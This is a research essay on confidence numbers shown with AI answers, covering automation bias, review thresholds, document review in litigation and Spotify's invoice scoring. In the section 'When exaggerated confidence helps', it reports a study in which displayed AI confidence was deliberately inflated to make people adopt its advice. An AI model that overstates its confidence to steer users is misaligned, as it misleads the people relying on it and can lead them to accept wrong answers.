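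### Confidence in safety arguments

Safety engineers have had a closer equivalent of the AI confidence number since the 1990s. In some industries, a company must write a safety case before it runs a dangerous system, with the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough. Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in that conclusion. An engineer rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into one figure for the whole argument.

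Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these techniques for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example they could not use to build a test.

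One technique gave an argument covering 21 hazards a score of 0.80 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence on one hazard was very bad, and the score only fell to 0.77. But when they counted 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed. Another technique based confidence in a system's safety partly on confidence that engineers had found all its hazards. Cutting the confidence that they had found them all from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

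Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment. One was an experiment on 31 master's students, and the other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no data to base that opinion on.

They also respond to an argument much like the general's, that assessors have to judge confidence somehow and so should use an unproven technique if nothing better exists. They reply that an unproven number may be riskier than an equally unproven description, because the number looks more precise and readers may trust it more. They conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system unless there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy.

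Work on the numbers continued, but the criticism had an effect. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method in which assessors calculate confidence only after checking that an argument is logically sound. An argument that depended on a worthless list of hazards would fail this check. If someone did the calculation anyway, they would multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list, so the result would be close to zero.

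Bloomfield and Rushby also gave up most uses of two formulas they had recommended. One multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other adds up the doubts. With twenty claims at 95% each, multiplication gives $0.95^{20}$, about 36%, while the doubts add up to 100% and leave no confidence. Both formulas give very low results for almost any large argument. Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend the formulas only in special cases and to notice where an argument needs more investigation.

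Practitioners seem much less keen on these numbers than the researchers who invent them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few participants in the surveys and interviews they cite were enthusiastic, and that some doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". So not everyone wants a number, even where the stakes are high and the evidence is hard to weigh. Porter would expect roughly this reluctance from specialists who trust their own judgment.

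Bloomfield and Rushby give examples both for and against using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the assessment that it had a "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried that the space shuttle's O-ring seals would fail in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

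### What the buyer does next

All six explanations can account for somebody asking for a weak number, so the request alone isn't enough to tell them apart, though the buyer's later behavior might be.

| Why the buyer wants the number | Pays to test it? | Tunes the review threshold? | Cites it after a failure? | Drops it once errors appear? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To show careful management | Rarely | Little reason to | Yes, as proof of care | Only if the audience finds out |
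| To follow convention | Avoids it | No, because staff work around the number | Yes, as proof of proper procedure | Only when the convention changes |
| To answer outside distrust | Yes, if critics press | Sets a fixed rule and resists changing it | Yes, to show that nobody chose freely | Replaces it with another fixed rule |
| To avoid blame | Only if a good result seems likely | Sets it to move responsibility elsewhere | Yes, if the number was high | Quickly, if it starts to look incriminating |
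| A taste for confident advice | No | No | Not especially | Only for something that sounds as confident |
| To sort cases | Yes, if the savings cover the cost | Yes, using outcomes | As data for fixing the system | Yes, if it doesn't separate right from wrong |

Citing the number after a failure is weak evidence for any one explanation, because four of them predict it. Tuning the threshold with outcome data is much better evidence that a buyer wants to sort cases, since other buyers have no strong reason to do it. Buyers who only need to fill a software field won't test or tune anything, and they would be hard to distinguish in this table from people who like confident advice.

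An organization that refuses to pay for a test of its confidence numbers may simply be saving money. Measuring a figure near 87% to within two points takes about 1,100 checked summaries, which would cost £22,000 at £20 each. At a saving of £6 per summary, the insurer would need nearly 3,700 summaries to recover that. Testing whether the numbers separate better answers from worse ones at all is much cheaper. With a system as good as Two-level, 100 checks would make the difference between the two groups obvious. They would cost £2,000, which the insurer would recover after about 330 summaries. A small firm might still reasonably decline, but a large insurer that refuses even this test probably wants the number for some other reason.

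There is very little direct evidence about AI buyers. JustTesting's anecdote ends with the request, before any of the behavior in the table could appear. If the company Unless is right that buyers almost never ask whether anyone has tested a percentage, sorting probably isn't the usual motive. Developers' technical reports don't include calibration results, which also suggests that big customers aren't demanding them, though some may receive them privately.

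Experiments on AI show that sorting could work. Wang and colleagues improved every model's score by using its stated confidence to decide when it should abstain. This doesn't show that organizations want the numbers for that purpose. The other explanations come from older research that wasn't about AI. Feldman and March, Meyer and Rowan, Power, Porter, and Hood wrote about organizations and officials, and the experiments on taste were about human advisers. Applying any of this work to AI confidence numbers is an inference.

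The older cases may also exaggerate how hard it is to get rid of weak numbers. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses critics who said that the original argument "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that it drew on cases where the thing to be explained had already happened. The same objection can be made to the examples of Arrow's forecasts and risk matrices. People tell stories about them because they survived, and rarely about a manager who quietly drops a useless number after a bad test.

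An experiment could separate the motives more clearly. Meyer and Rowan suggested testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. Researchers could offer companies the same AI system in two versions, one that puts the confidence number in every report and one that shows it only to the staff who check answers. Buyers who want the number for sorting cases should be equally happy with either version, while those who want to impress a board, satisfy a convention or answer critics should pay more for the version that shows the number to outsiders. A third version could print the same figure, the system's tested overall accuracy, beside every answer. Buyers who only need a number to fill a field should accept that version.

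People in the same company might want a confidence number for different reasons. The purchasing manager may want something to show the board, while the claims team wants a way to sort its queue, and both would put the same requirement in the tender.

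## How people use a confidence number on the screen

A claims team that wants a confidence number for sorting its queue also needs handlers who look harder at a summary marked 55% and still catch some of the errors in those marked 95%. Psychologists studied how people treat advice from machines long before language models existed. More recently, researchers have run experiments that vary the confidence shown on the screen and record what people do.

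### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when checking it would have shown it was wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of mistake. A claims handler who rejects a valid claim because the system wrongly flagged it as fraud makes an error of commission. A handler who overlooks a forged invoice because the system didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

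Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the early experiments and found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed how often automation bias occurs and what reduces it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been right, they are handling several tasks and their shift is ending. A claims office could meet all of these conditions every afternoon. Automation bias is also reportedly strongest when a system labels a case normal, and a high confidence number reassures people in much the same way.

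Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience protected them only partly.

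Other results are milder. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians also showed automation bias, or too much trust in automated output, when a language model's advice was wrong.

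*Check the box!*, a paper on software for selecting job applicants, summarizes attempts in flight simulators to reduce the bias. Making people responsible for accuracy helped, and so did telling them about the bias and urging them to verify. Crews were as prone to it as people working alone, so an insurer that adds a second reviewer may gain less than it expects.

Laziness explains only some of this over-reliance. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that it often comes from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and that it depends on the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. If a system is right 95% of the time and checking an answer takes ten minutes, a handler who accepts the output unchecked may be making a sensible choice that occasionally goes wrong. A confidence number ought to help, because it could show which answers are worth checking.

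### People follow the label

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), well above the 26% that people scored in a pilot.

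On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, meaning that the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The label did not match on seven, and the remaining five had the medium label.

| | Label matched the advice | Label didn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 47% | 25% |
| Automation bias index | 0.14 | 0.46 |
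| Conservatism index | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The automation bias index compares how often people with a right answer switched to wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. The conservatism index compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they took it, so a value above 1 means they rejected it more often. Labeling good advice "low" confidence led many people to reject it and keep their wrong answer.

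Fregosi and colleagues call the matched cases "calibrated", but calibration describes groups of answers, and even a perfectly calibrated system gets some high-confidence answers wrong. The experiment varied something closer to discrimination, since the label pointed either toward the right decision or away from it. Someone who trusted every answer labeled "high" and ignored every answer labeled "low" would do well on the matched puzzles and badly on the others.

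The experiment is good evidence that people follow the label, but we can't tell from it what happens when a system shows 95% but should show 80%. The matched and mismatched cases also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles.

Participants rated advice with a matching label as slightly more useful, 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they sensed that something was wrong when the label didn't match. The label itself made a bigger difference, with advice marked "high" scoring 2.48 and advice marked "low" scoring 1.87. This fits Price and Stone's finding that people prefer confident advice from human advisers.

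*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) tested whether showing confidence is better than showing none. In the study, 135 people identified objects in distorted images, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's top answer, while the others saw the possible answers in shades of green, darker for higher confidence.

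The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, and lowered them by 23% with the worst, which was less accurate than people. These effects are small: someone who would otherwise have been right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier and 64% with the worst.

The shading that showed a classifier's confidence also led participants with the worst classifier to switch their answers more often, and those with the best classifier to switch less often. It seems to have helped people be selective about the best classifier's advice, but to have given extra weight to the worst classifier's bad advice. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of poor accuracy from that of poor calibration, because the worst classifier was also the worst calibrated.

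### Whether people notice that the number is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing calibration, and they used percentages. They asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

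| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's confidence was off by ten points in either direction, people lost nearly half of the benefit. Few of them noticed the error. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

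In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. This time 74% recognized the overconfidence. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers and rejected more of the good ones, so their results didn't significantly improve. A warning that the numbers run ten points high doesn't identify the wrong answers, and it may make all the answers look worse. The warning that JustTesting's colleagues gave their clients might not have helped the people who use the screen much, even if somebody had passed it on.

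People can learn to correct a misleading number by themselves if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's judgment of which color had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right, then immediately found out whether it was. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence numbers meant. The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions.

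| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is the chance that the participant gives it of being right, then

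$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is the participant's general trust in the AI, and the slope $w$ is how much the number affects them. After each trial the participant compares $v$ with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

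The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine the size of the adjustment. People adjust their trust more after a surprise than after an expected result, so a confident mistake sharply reduces it.

In the overconfident version, the average participant began with $b = 0.62$ and a slope of about 0.5, and ended with $b = -1.9$ and a slope of about 2.8. By the formula, the average participant first took a stated confidence of 60% to mean about a 70% chance of being right, and later about 32%. The true chance was about 1%, so the later estimate had improved a lot but was still too high.

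The reversed version was much harder. By the end, 44% of its participants were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in the other versions. On average, their slope was close to zero, which means they had more or less stopped using the number rather than continuing to trust high values. Reversed confidence also occurs in real models. Several in Lee's handwriting test were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

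These results probably exaggerate how quickly a claims handler would learn. The AI's right and wrong answers hardly overlapped in confidence, and the settings imply an AUROC above 0.99. The better models in other tests have scored nearer 0.75. With a signal that weak, a handler would need many more cases to notice a pattern.

A handler would also need to find out which answers were right, and it is unclear how many workplaces provide that. Li and Steyvers expect people to learn more slowly when feedback comes late or never. If a handler learned the truth about one summary in 50, it would take 2,500 summaries to get the 50 pieces of feedback that participants got in about nine minutes. That feedback would also be biased. A handler who rechecks only the summaries with low numbers finds out how often those are wrong, but learns about a wrong summary marked "95%" only when somebody complains,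 and overpaid customers rarely complain.

### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

A handler's main protection against a wrong answer is the feeling that something isn't right. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI's confidence can change that feeling. In the study, 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and stated their confidence in each. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence also averaged about 80%.

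People's confidence in their own predictions moved toward the AI's while they worked with it. After they stopped using the AI, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start, though the effect was fairly small. Participants' accuracy was about 64% and didn't significantly change, so anyone whose confidence fully matched the AI's would have been overconfident by about 16 percentage points. Immediate feedback weakened the effect. All the participants worked with the AI in the middle stage, so there was no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed without it.

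People's confidence in their own answers affects whether they take advice. In a visual-puzzle experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by 42%. If the AI's confidence number also changes how sure people feel, their resistance to the AI depends partly on that number.

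Professionals respond to confidence numbers too, although the evidence is thinner. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 80% accurate. Scores below 90% made the clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and spend longer on the diagnosis, which is roughly how a careful reader should respond.

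The abstract also reports that high scores "substantially increased trust" and caused overreliance. The results don't support the claim about trust, because the increase was small and not statistically significant ($p = 0.169$). Diagnostic performance fell significantly with high scores, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. The estimated fall with low scores was nearly six times as large but not significant, and this odd pattern makes it unwise to simply repeat the paper's conclusions about performance. Every clinician also went through the conditions in the same order, starting without any confidence scores, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison.

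### What people infer from the wording

Many AI answers have no confidence number beside them, and readers judge the model's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well this works. They showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

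| Model and task | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but very little of that information reached readers. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

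These models are old now. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of internal confidence evenly, which probably makes right and wrong answers easier to separate than they would be in an office. Still, the gap is a reason to display some indication of confidence, because a fluent summary of the kitchen claim would look equally convincing whether or not the model had strong evidence for the date of the burst pipe.

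Wording that reflects the model's confidence can reduce the gap. In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates moved accordingly. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the original explanations.

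### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) that people can do better with confidence numbers that are deliberately too high. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which of two periods a painting came from, by moving a pointer along a scale. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while individuals were right 64% to 73% of the time.

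In a study described in Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), participants kept their original answer about half the time, even though the AI's advice was usually better than their own judgment. They tended to ignore advice shown with 60% to 70% confidence and changed their answers far more often at 80% to 90%.

The researchers therefore built a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose a new confidence scale. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, the new display is

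$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes a recommendation with 50% confidence appear with 73% confidence, without changing the recommended answer.

In a new experiment with 50 people per task, the exaggerated version improved final accuracy by about 2 to 6 points. British participants gained 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 points on photographs of cities. Gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate.

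Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy alone, $m$ the AI's accuracy and $f$ the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer. If people adopt right and wrong advice equally often, their final accuracy is

$$(1-f)\,h + f\,m$$

so raising $f$ by $\Delta f$ changes it by $\Delta f\,(m-h)$. On the paintings, $m$ was 90% and $h$ was 64%, and following the advice in ten more cases out of 100 would add 2.6 points. If an AI were right 60% of the time and a handler 80% of the time, the same change would subtract 2 points.

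Exaggerated confidence therefore works by making people follow a better adviser more often, but it can fail if the extra trust goes to wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' first experiment with city photographs, the overconfident AI produced a smaller gain than the well-calibrated one. From their statistical analysis, they attribute about 2.9 points of benefit to people adopting more advice and about 6.2 points of loss to people following wrong advice.

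Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead people and isn't currently suitable for practical use. They gave participants no feedback on individual answers, tested no experts, and didn't study what happens as people get used to the system. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials, so the benefit might disappear in any workplace where people find out whether the answers were right.

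### A number or an explanation

An insurer could also give its handlers the model's reasons. Cohen and colleagues compared reasons with confidence numbers using visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Each participant worked on ten puzzles with an AI that was right on six. Some saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, and others saw it with a probability for every option. The researchers repeated the comparison with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. "Recovery" here means rejecting a wrong AI answer and choosing the right one.

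| Task and support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities recovered from 30 of 80 wrong AI answers, while people shown explanations recovered from 13 of 80. Each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers. The overall difference in recovery among the four kinds of AI support narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.055$), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly either.

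The two groups also used different AI systems, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplying the answers and explanations and a specialized puzzle-solving network supplying the probabilities. The systems may have made different mistakes, some easier to spot than others. A probability for every option is also more informative than a single "87%". If an AI gives 45% to its wrong choice and 40% to the right one, the user can see which option to check next.

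On the LSAT questions, where ChatGPT-5 supplied both the explanations and the probabilities, people who saw explanations were right 72.5% of the time, while those who saw probabilities were right 47% of the time. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so the people who saw probabilities would have done better by accepting all of its answers. They also did slightly worse than people who saw only the AI's answer.

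The difference may depend on whether people can check the reasoning. People can read an argument about an LSAT question and find the faulty step, but it is harder to check a description of a visual pattern against the pattern. In an earlier experiment with the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that adding an explanation made 27 participants more confident but no more accurate. A contract or a claims file is more like an LSAT question, so an explanation that cites particular pages may be more useful there than a percentage.

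### What decides whether the number helps

A confidence number can improve decisions only if readers have some way to act on a low one. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence, people became better at judging which answers were wrong, but their own final answers didn't improve. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A claims handler can act on a low number more easily, by checking the invoice in the file.

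A confidence number that carries no information can still change what people do. Flat-95 shows 95% on every summary and is right 80% of the time. Its number can't help anyone choose which summaries to check, but it could lead handlers to accept more of them. That could raise handlers' accuracy a little if they would have been right 70% of the time alone, but it would lower it if they would have been right 90% of the time. The harm is greatest where competent people stop making checks that would have caught the errors.

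People may also fail to respond to an improvement in the number. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people probabilities of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor event. They gave 175 people probabilities of a borrower repaying a loan and asked how likely they would be to approve it. Calibrating the rain forecasts reduced their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the originals, and their trust didn't change. The original forecasts had an average error of about nine points, which is hard to notice over 20 forecasts.

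Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers made the probabilities more extreme. They relied on prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks, in which a stated probability $p$ feels like

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With Nizri and colleagues' value of $\gamma = 0.71$, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so the system would show roughly 90% when the real chance was 79%. They measured how closely people's actions tracked the forecasts, which isn't the same as whether people made better decisions. The forecasts were about the weather or a borrower, not the chance that an AI's answer was correct.

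People followed verbal labels in Fregosi and colleagues' puzzles, percentages in the city photographs and shades of green in the distorted images, so the general tendency to follow displayed confidence doesn't depend on the format. But none of these experiments compared a group given a percentage with one given the equivalent word, so it is hard to say whether percentages work differently from words. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels partly because people disagree about what percentages mean. They point out that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

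Numbers have an advantage over words for people who get feedback. In Li and Steyvers's overconfident version, the best rule was to trust the AI only above about 75%, and many participants came close to finding it. They couldn't have found it if the screen had shown "high" for everything above 50%, because that label would have covered most of the right answers and about half of the wrong ones. A designer who uses words has to choose the cutoffs in advance, and handlers can't correct them from experience.

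## How a threshold decides which answers get reviewed

An organization can set a threshold, such as 90%, so that answers scoring above it go through without review and a person checks the rest. Handlers then don't have to interpret every confidence number. They never see most of the numbers, so the effect of a number on their judgment matters less than where the organization sets the threshold.

### Ten thousand claims

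Suppose an insurer's system processes 10,000 claims and gets 1,500 of them wrong. Handlers check every claim with a confidence score below 90%. How much this helps depends on how well the score separates the claims the system got wrong from those it got right.

| | Informative score | Uninformative score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that pass without review | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors among them | 210 (3%) | 1,350 (15%) |
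| Claims that handlers review | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 1,290 (43%) | 150 (15%) |

The uninformative score is nearly always high and is unrelated to which claims are wrong. The 1,000 claims below the threshold therefore have the same 15% error rate as the others, and the handlers would have found as many errors by picking 1,000 claims at random.

At the earlier prices of £20 for a check and £200 for a missed error, using the informative score costs £102,000 in total, if handlers catch every error they look at. Using the uninformative score costs £290,000. Checking every claim would cost £200,000 and checking none would cost £300,000, so using the uninformative score is barely better than having no review.

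A compliance dashboard would look the same for both systems, because handlers reviewed every claim with a confidence score below 90%. If it also showed the share of claims that needed no human work, the worse system would look better, with 90% of claims compared with 70% for the other.

### What a cutoff needs from the score

If the insurer has enough staff for 3,000 checks, it could ignore the 90% threshold and review the 3,000 claims with the lowest scores. This method requires discrimination but not calibration, because only the order of the scores matters.

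A fixed cutoff depends on what the figure means. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, $c$ the cost of a check and $L$ the cost of a missed error, a check is worthwhile when $(1-p)L > c$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

At £20 and £200, this gives a threshold of 90%. But the insurer has only the score, and can use it in place of $p$ only if it is calibrated. A system could rank claims perfectly and still score them all above 90%, and then handlers would review none of them.

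Even calibrated confidence scores may not help decide which claims to review. If a calibrated system gave every claim 85%, a 90% cutoff would send all 10,000 claims to review and an 80% cutoff would send none.

An insurer can still use a fixed cutoff if its scores rank claims well but are badly calibrated. To set the cutoff, it has to check some claims at each score level and find where the error rate falls to 10%, which might be at a score of 97% or 60%. The insurer also needs to recheck the cutoff whenever the claims change, because a cutoff can fail on new cases, as Brom and Weigang's English cutoff for Jev did in most other locales.

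### Document review in litigation

Lawyers have used cutoffs like this for more than a decade. In American civil cases, each side must hand over documents that respond to the other's requests, and there may be millions to search. In technology-assisted review, software scores each document by how likely it is to be responsive. A federal judge first approved the method in 2012.

Epiq, which sells document review, explains the procedure in *Why Confidence Scoring With LLMs Is Dangerous*. The software ranks the documents by score, and the legal team chooses a cutoff. The scores matter only because they produce the ranking. Lowering the cutoff finds more responsive documents but also brings in more irrelevant ones, and Epiq calls the choice "a value judgement".

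A language model can give the same document a different score each time it runs. To show the effect, Epiq added random noise to a hypothetical set of scores, and the ranking got much worse. Epiq says a single noisy run underestimates how good the model is. That may be true, but a legal team that chose its documents from that run would still get the worse result. Averaging several runs would help, though it multiplies the cost.

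A team can also set more than one cutoff. In an account on the website of Relativity, which sells review software, a team grouped 46 document requests into 10 prompts. The software ranked each document from 0 to 4 on each issue, so the team could choose a different cutoff for each issue. An insurer could similarly set a stricter cutoff for payment amounts than for postcodes.

Lawyers check a cutoff partly by sampling the documents the software discarded. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, and recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. In the claims example, the passed claims correspond to the discarded documents and the errors to the responsive ones. The informative score has an elusion of 3% and a recall of 86%, compared with 15% and 10% for the uninformative one.

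When most cases pass, even a low error rate among them can account for a large share of all the errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (three of the five work at Relativity), gives an example with a million documents, of which 100,000 are responsive. The software discards 900,000, and 5% of those, or 45,000, are responsive. The review therefore found only 55,000 of the 100,000, so recall is 55% rather than the 95% that people often assume from 5% elusion.

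### Spotify's invoices

Spotify needed confidence scores for software that reads invoices from suppliers around the world. Its *Building Confidence* gives two reasons: to let people review doubtful answers, and to meet regulatory requirements such as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an American law on company accounts. Spotify's account is better evidence than a vendor's marketing page that regulation creates some of the demand for confidence numbers, but it doesn't identify a provision that calls for a score on each answer.

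Spotify's team tested three methods of scoring confidence. The first used a separate model to grade the answers, but its scores were hard to interpret and changed from run to run. The second averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer, and the result had no clear relationship with accuracy. In the third, five models read the same invoice, and the score was the share that agreed. The team chose this method because its score rose with accuracy.

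Averaging token probabilities can hide one doubtful digit among several certain ones, as with the date of the burst pipe. The second method's failure therefore doesn't show that token probabilities are useless.

Spotify then gave the more accurate models more weight in the vote and corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating raw scores to observed accuracy. Each field had its own correction because the same level of agreement could correspond to different accuracy for an invoice total and an invoice number. A correction like this doesn't change how answers rank within a field, but it matters when a single cutoff applies to several fields.

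Voting worked badly for long text because models word the same description differently. Spotify tried grouping similar answers and asking another model to pick the majority answer, but both methods missed some differences, such as "0" and "O". It eventually split addresses into street, city, state and postal code.

The number of models also limits how finely the threshold can be set. With seven equally weighted models, the score can be 86% or 100% but nothing in between, so a 90% threshold requires all seven to agree. In Spotify's example, six of the seven gave the right answer, and the threshold rejected it. Running each model with five different prompts produced 35 answers, 33 of which agreed, so the answer passed with a score of 94%.

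The 35 answers came from only seven models, which may make the same mistakes, so they don't provide five times as much evidence as one answer from each model. The finer scale could also let wrong answers through, and we can't tell how often from one example where the answer was right. Spotify doesn't report how many wrong invoices passed.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

The calculation for the 90% cutoff assumed that handlers always find the right answer. If an answer has a chance $r$ of being right after review, review is worthwhile only when

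$$p < r - \frac{c}{L}$$

If handlers are right 95% of the time, the insurer's cutoff falls from 90% to 85%. If they are right less often, it falls further, and review can make some answers less accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this in an online fact-checking experiment. They used GPT-4o's token probabilities to estimate how likely each of a set of Wikipedia-based statements was to be true, then calibrated the estimates against the known answers. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen. Participants could look things up and earned money for being right.

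This gave the researchers a curve, $V(x)$, for how often people were right when the AI's estimate was $x$. Simply following the AI would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The best rule for accuracy gives each statement to whichever does better:

$$\max\{V(x),\ x,\ 1-x\}$$

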